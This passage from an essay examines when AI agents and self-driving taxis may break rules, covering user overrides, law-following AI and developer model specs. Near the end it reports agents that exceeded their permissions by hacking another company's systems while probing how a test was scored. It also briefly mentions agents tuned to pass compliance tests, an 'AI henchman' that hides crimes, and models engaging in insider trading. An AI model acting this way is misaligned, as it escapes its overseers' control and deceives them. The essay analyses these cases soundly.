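| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No | The passenger wants to drive along a crowded pavement |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | The passenger wants to go off-road, which would damage the taxi |
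| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | The passenger wants an illegal U-turn on an empty street |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | The passenger wants a detour that would delay the next pick-up |

A user can force a machine to break a norm only if they understand that it will do so and accept liability. Like the proposal on disobedience, this paper is conceptual and has no experiments.

The argument for this allocation starts from the view that machines are tools for carrying out people's wishes. Machines also make mistakes, and a passenger may have information the taxi lacks, such as that she needs to get to hospital. The driver of an ordinary car can make an illegal U-turn and answer for it later, and the override gives a taxi passenger the same choice. Requiring machines to refuse every illegal order would remove that choice. Passengers can accept a risk to themselves, but they can't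 consent for the people on the pavement, so they can't override refusals that protect others.

One weakness is that an order can harm others without being dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because sending them is immoral. The table would let a fraudster override that refusal by accepting liability. Slavkovik and colleagues want such overrides to go through a dialogue with the machine, but they don't say when the machine should refuse the override. Accepting liability does little for the victims if the fraudster can't pay or the police can't find him. It also does little to deter a rich owner.

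The late passenger's case raises a similar problem. Driving along an empty pavement to catch a train failed four of the six conditions for a justified violation. But if the taxi detects nobody there, it may class the order as merely illegal and let the passenger override its refusal. If its sensors have missed a child in a doorway, the override removes the protection that the ban on pavement driving was meant to give. A court might also refuse to let the manufacturer pass its share of the blame to a passenger who used the override.

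The paper contradicts itself about danger to the user. It says that the blind handler should have no choice when the robot guide dog refuses to cross, yet its table says users can override refusals that protect only themselves. The cases may differ in what the user knows. A surgeon who insists on a risky procedure understands the risk, while the handler doesn't know that a car is coming. The robot could refuse until it has told her about the car, then let her override it.

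The stakes could matter as well as the type of reason. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman, 2025) considers a care robot that has to balance a person's autonomy against preventing harm when it gives them medication. What the robot should do depends partly on how urgently the person needs the medication. By the same reasoning, a user might be free to override an agent's refusal when the agent objects to a minor breach of etiquette, but not when it objects to a serious fraud.

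Refusals meant to protect other people can also be wrong. Suppose the taxi won't mount the kerb to let the fire engine pass because it has misclassified a cardboard figure outside a shop as a pedestrian. The passenger can see the mistake but can't override the refusal, and the people in the burning building wait longer for help. Letting any passenger overrule a safety refusal would endanger real pedestrians. A safer design might give that power to a fire officer at the scene or a remote operator who can see the taxi's cameras, and record who used it and why.

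## Should machines be allowed to break the law?

One proposal for user overrides would let a passenger who accepts liability have a taxi make an illegal U-turn. Some legal scholars instead want powerful AI agents to refuse illegal orders from anyone, even someone who accepts liability.

### Agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent should be loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it works for, only within the law. It concerns software that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, which did not exist when it was written.

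O'Keefe and colleagues fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its principal. It would reason like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't stop him, or a self-driving taxi that compares what it gains by breaking a rule with the expected fine. A henchman could also be a better accomplice than a person. It would have no selfish reason to testify against its principal, its memory could be erasable, and it might hide a crime even from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to want such agents, because every legal limit makes an agent less useful to someone with few scruples.

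Current law places duties on people and organisations, so it isn't obvious what law an agent would be following. O'Keefe and colleagues want legislatures to give agents duties without giving them rights. They write that we don't blame a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Many crimes depend on intent, which a court could infer from the agent's instructions or its written reasoning. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler option that needs no new law, in which designers build an agent to follow the rules that would apply to a human in its place.

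O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence that a victim can sue over. They don't ask agents to obey every law, and they care much more that an agent refrains from murder than from jaywalking. The ban on driving on the pavement probably falls in between, since it protects lives but most breaches are minor. O'Keefe and colleagues leave robots aside, so their article isn't a proposal about taxis.

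O'Keefe and colleagues make their strongest case for designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders when the agents work for a government. In one of their scenarios, a president who is losing an election orders military AI agents to kill her opponent, and the agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a legal duty to refuse that order, even if the president were immune from prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when the law should require this design outside government.

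More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they disagreed about whether lawsuits would be enough to control private companies. Some thought companies would be careful enough if they were liable for their agents' wrongs, as employers are for their employees'. Sceptics replied that insurers would often pay the damages. Liability would then make agents safer only if insurers could price the risk accurately or help to reduce it, and they seem to have had little success doing either in cybersecurity.

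Few workshop participants disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than they deter its human officials. Immunity protects many officials, and governments pay damages out of public money. Human officials may still fear prison or disgrace, but an agent built only to do what its principal wants would, by default, fear neither. The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe is director of research, hosted the workshop, so this agreement isn't independent support for the proposal.

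To enforce a requirement that AI agents obey the law, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest testing agents before governments deploy them and letting people cancel contracts that an agent willing to break the law tricked them into. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers might tune their agents to pass such tests, which could leave subtler violations undetected.

### Why law and not morality

If developers gave agents ethical limits instead of legal ones, people would disagree about whose ethics to use. In early 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of building its own politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic the law is a more legitimate guide for machines than any company's values, because elected representatives make it. People also largely agree on where to find the law, and legal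 rules tend to be clearer than moral ones. Courts can settle disputes about what a law means, and there is no equivalent authority for moral disputes.

Developers sell agents in many countries, and the argument from elections has less force in those where nobody elected the lawmakers. Kolt and colleagues point out that an agent might have to choose between the laws of the places where it operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, its user or the people it affects live.

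The argument from clarity is weakest in hard cases, which the agent would have to interpret before any court did. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two methods:

- The agent could rely on its own reading of the law. It might then reach a radical conclusion and act on it, which could destabilise the legal system.
- It could predict how a court would rule. This ties it to a human authority, but many rules that bind governments never come before a court. The agent would also have to leave out predictions based on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon.

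One ruling by a single judge might change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

They don't claim that the law is enough, and they leave room for agents to reason about morality too. Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe, call legal compliance a lower bound. A taxi might break no law by leaving a frightened passenger on a dark road, but that would still be wrong.

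### How strict should compliance be?

O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following agents to break the law occasionally. It can be hard to predict how a law applies to new facts, and they think legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. In their research agenda, they ask how rigorously an agent should comply, but answer only that a complete ban on breaking the law is probably wrong. They don't say when an agent may break it.

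Kolt and colleagues add that the law itself excuses, justifies or forgives some violations, for example through the defence of necessity. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which they cite, allows this defence for an act that someone believes necessary to avoid a greater harm than the one the law is meant to prevent, unless the legislature plainly meant to exclude the defence. Where such a defence exists, a taxi that followed the whole law could mount the kerb for the fire engine.

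But a court applies the defence only afterwards. At the kerb, the taxi has to compare the danger to pedestrians with the danger to people in the fire and predict whether a court would agree with its judgement. So a law-following agent still has to weigh harms in an emergency, although the law specifies which harms to compare.

Lawmakers also write rules expecting the police to enforce them only partly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even in a medical emergency, when many people would expect a driver to speed. Such a car would apply the limit more strictly than the public has accepted. One could reply that partial enforcement is often unfair, because it lets officials choose whom to punish, and that a fleet of cars that always obeyed the limit would show legislators which limits need changing. Those changes may help future patients,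 but they would come too late for a patient who needs to reach a hospital now.

### Unjust laws and the spirit of the law

Kolt and colleagues write that a robustly aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find it harder to say what an agent should do about, for example, a tax law that harms a minority with too little political power to change it. An agent that chose which laws to follow could undermine their equal application and eventually the rule of law.

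One possible response is to align agents with international human rights law where a country's own law violates it. The agent would still follow a public standard rather than its developer's opinions. However, human rights are broad principles, so someone would have to decide whether a particular law, such as a tax, violates one.

The law itself sometimes requires an agent to disobey. A soldier who refuses an order to kill the president's opponent is following the law, because a higher rule makes the order unlawful. Bertea goes further and argues that people can have a legal duty to break an enacted law. If he is right, an instruction to "follow the law" doesn't always mean obeying the statute.

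An agent can also obey the wording of a law but defeat its purpose, like Alcaraz's taxi that waited until evening so it could speed. Kolt and colleagues use the term "legal zero-days" for unnoticed loopholes, by analogy with undiscovered flaws in software. One approach they discuss is to design agents that accept the law as a standard for their own conduct instead of treating it as a set of penalties to avoid.

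Katalina Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that following a law's spirit still requires value judgements. To decide whether mounting the kerb fits the spirit of the pavement ban, a taxi has to work out what the ban is for and how much that purpose matters when lives are at stake elsewhere. Earlier court decisions can narrow the answer, so the agent has more guidance than it would from ethics alone. But this advantage is smallest in the unusual cases where an agent has a good reason to break a rule.

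### Driverless vehicles

Governments have already had to consider these questions for cars. In 2018, the law reform bodies of England and Wales and of Scotland asked the public whether a self-driving car should be able to mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by an expert group advising the European Commission, treats traffic rules as a means to road safety. Where a rule conflicts with safety, the group wanted policymakers to consider changing the rule, letting the car break it, or having the car hand control to a human who can decide. In a driverless taxi, that human would have to be a remote operator who could respond in time.

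Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) used speeding and mounting the pavement to explore this recommendation in *Ethics of automated vehicles*. They argue that current traffic rules don't suit automated cars, but that a separate set for them would also be inappropriate. Instead, public bodies would define an "ethical goal function" with input from citizens. The function would score the possible outcomes of a manoeuvre, and cars would try to achieve the best score. Value judgements that manufacturers now make in private would then have public authority. But somebody would have to assign numbers to harms such as a pedestrian's broken leg or a fire engine's delay, which a traffic code doesn't require.

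From late 2020, Tesla let test versions of its driving software break the law by rolling through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the car detected nobody nearby. After discussions with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and removed the feature with a software update. The feature followed a descriptive norm, since many human drivers do the same, but saving a few seconds doesn't justify breaking a rule the way preventing serious harm can.

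Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car counts as driving legally only if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. A car can therefore meet the standard and still commit some offences, but the standard concerns how often they happen, not whether there was a good reason for them.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because it had no driver. From July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 lets officers send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer in such cases. The law also requires companies to direct their cars away from an emergency within two minutes of a message from officials. If this works, fewer taxis will block a fire engine with no way to move aside except onto the pavement.

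The violations that regulators have investigated recently look like mistakes rather than justified exceptions. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo taxis that passed stopped school buses, and in December the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct their software. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. NHTSA also began investigating Tesla's driving software in October 2025, after reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. These cases don't show how well a car would judge a real conflict between a rule and someone's life.

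### What developers tell their models

Developers of language models publish documents describing how the models should behave. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which tells models to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions themselves. Later 2025 editions also tell models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

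Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, from 2023, favoured the responses least associated with illegal activity. It also included principles based on legal texts such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kolt and colleagues note that the revised version, published in January 2026, does not. The revised version leaves more to the model's judgement. Claude should follow relevant laws as a good professional would, with conscience as a backstop in case the law permits something terrible. It may voice disagreement and, as a conscientious objector, refuse a task it considers seriously wrong, but it may not resist through deception or sabotage. The document also almost entirely rules out unauthorised whistleblowing for now.

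Conscientious refusal suits a chatbot, because declining to write something rarely puts anyone in immediate danger. It wouldn't help the taxi, which harms people by staying where it is, or an agent that controls the doors of a burning building and has orders to keep them locked. Neither company's document gives a model general permission to break the law for a good reason, so a developer who wanted an agent to act in such cases would have to add it.

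A written instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, either. O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how well the companies' models follow the law in practice, and Kolt and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which some models engaged in insider trading.

### How often would an agent be right?

The earlier taxi fleet example showed that when real emergencies are rare, most violations are needless even if the agent has good judgement. As an invented example, suppose an agent meets 100,000 situations in which it could break a rule, and breaking it would be warranted in one out of every 1,000. The agent recognises 95% of the warranted cases but also wrongly sees a good reason in 1% of the others. It then breaks the rule 95 times with good reason and 999 times without, so only about 9% of its violations are warranted. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes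 and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Warranted violations | Needless violations | Share warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| The agent recognises every warranted case | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| One case in 100 is warranted | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| One case in 100,000 is warranted | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
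| A separate check approves 95% of the warranted violations and 5% of the needless ones | 90 | 50 | 64% |

Warranted cases are so rare that recognising more of them hardly matters. Reducing false alarms matters much more. A separate check can reduce them, but only if it makes different mistakes from the agent. A remote operator who sees only what the taxi's faulty siren detector reports would approve most of its errors. People can also cause false alarms deliberately, for instance by playing a recorded siren to make taxis clear the road.

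The 9% share does not settle whether discretion is worth allowing, because it does not measure how bad each mistake is. An agent that never broke the rule would fail in all 100 warranted cases. The agent in the example prevents 95 of those failures but adds 999 needless violations. If only the harm from these two kinds of mistake matters, discretion is better when a failure is more than about 10.5 times (999 ÷ 95) as bad as a needless violation.

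The taxi easily passes this test if its needless violations put two wheels on an empty pavement for a few seconds, while failing to break the rule when necessary may leave someone to die in a fire. An agent with access to a bank's computers might not pass. If it wrongly decided that it had to hack another company, it could do as much damage as it was trying to prevent. This supports O'Keefe and colleagues' view that agents should follow some laws more strictly than others, because mistakenly breaking the most important laws does the most harm.

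### Agents that exceed their permissions

The calculation assumes that an agent breaks a rule only when it thinks it has a good reason. Events in 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

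The agents in these reports were already exceeding their permissions, so telling them to obey the law might not have solved the problem. Better criteria for justified violations would not have solved it either, because the reports don't describe agents that misjudged an emergency. Developers also need regimentation, such as blocking an agent's access to outside systems, even though it prevents the agent from breaking a rule when it should.

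For most software agents, that drawback seems acceptable for now, because an agent that meets an unforeseen problem can usually stop and ask a person. A self-driving taxi in front of a fire engine may have only seconds to move, so its designers have a stronger reason to let it mount the kerb without asking, provided they have tested how often it does so by mistake.
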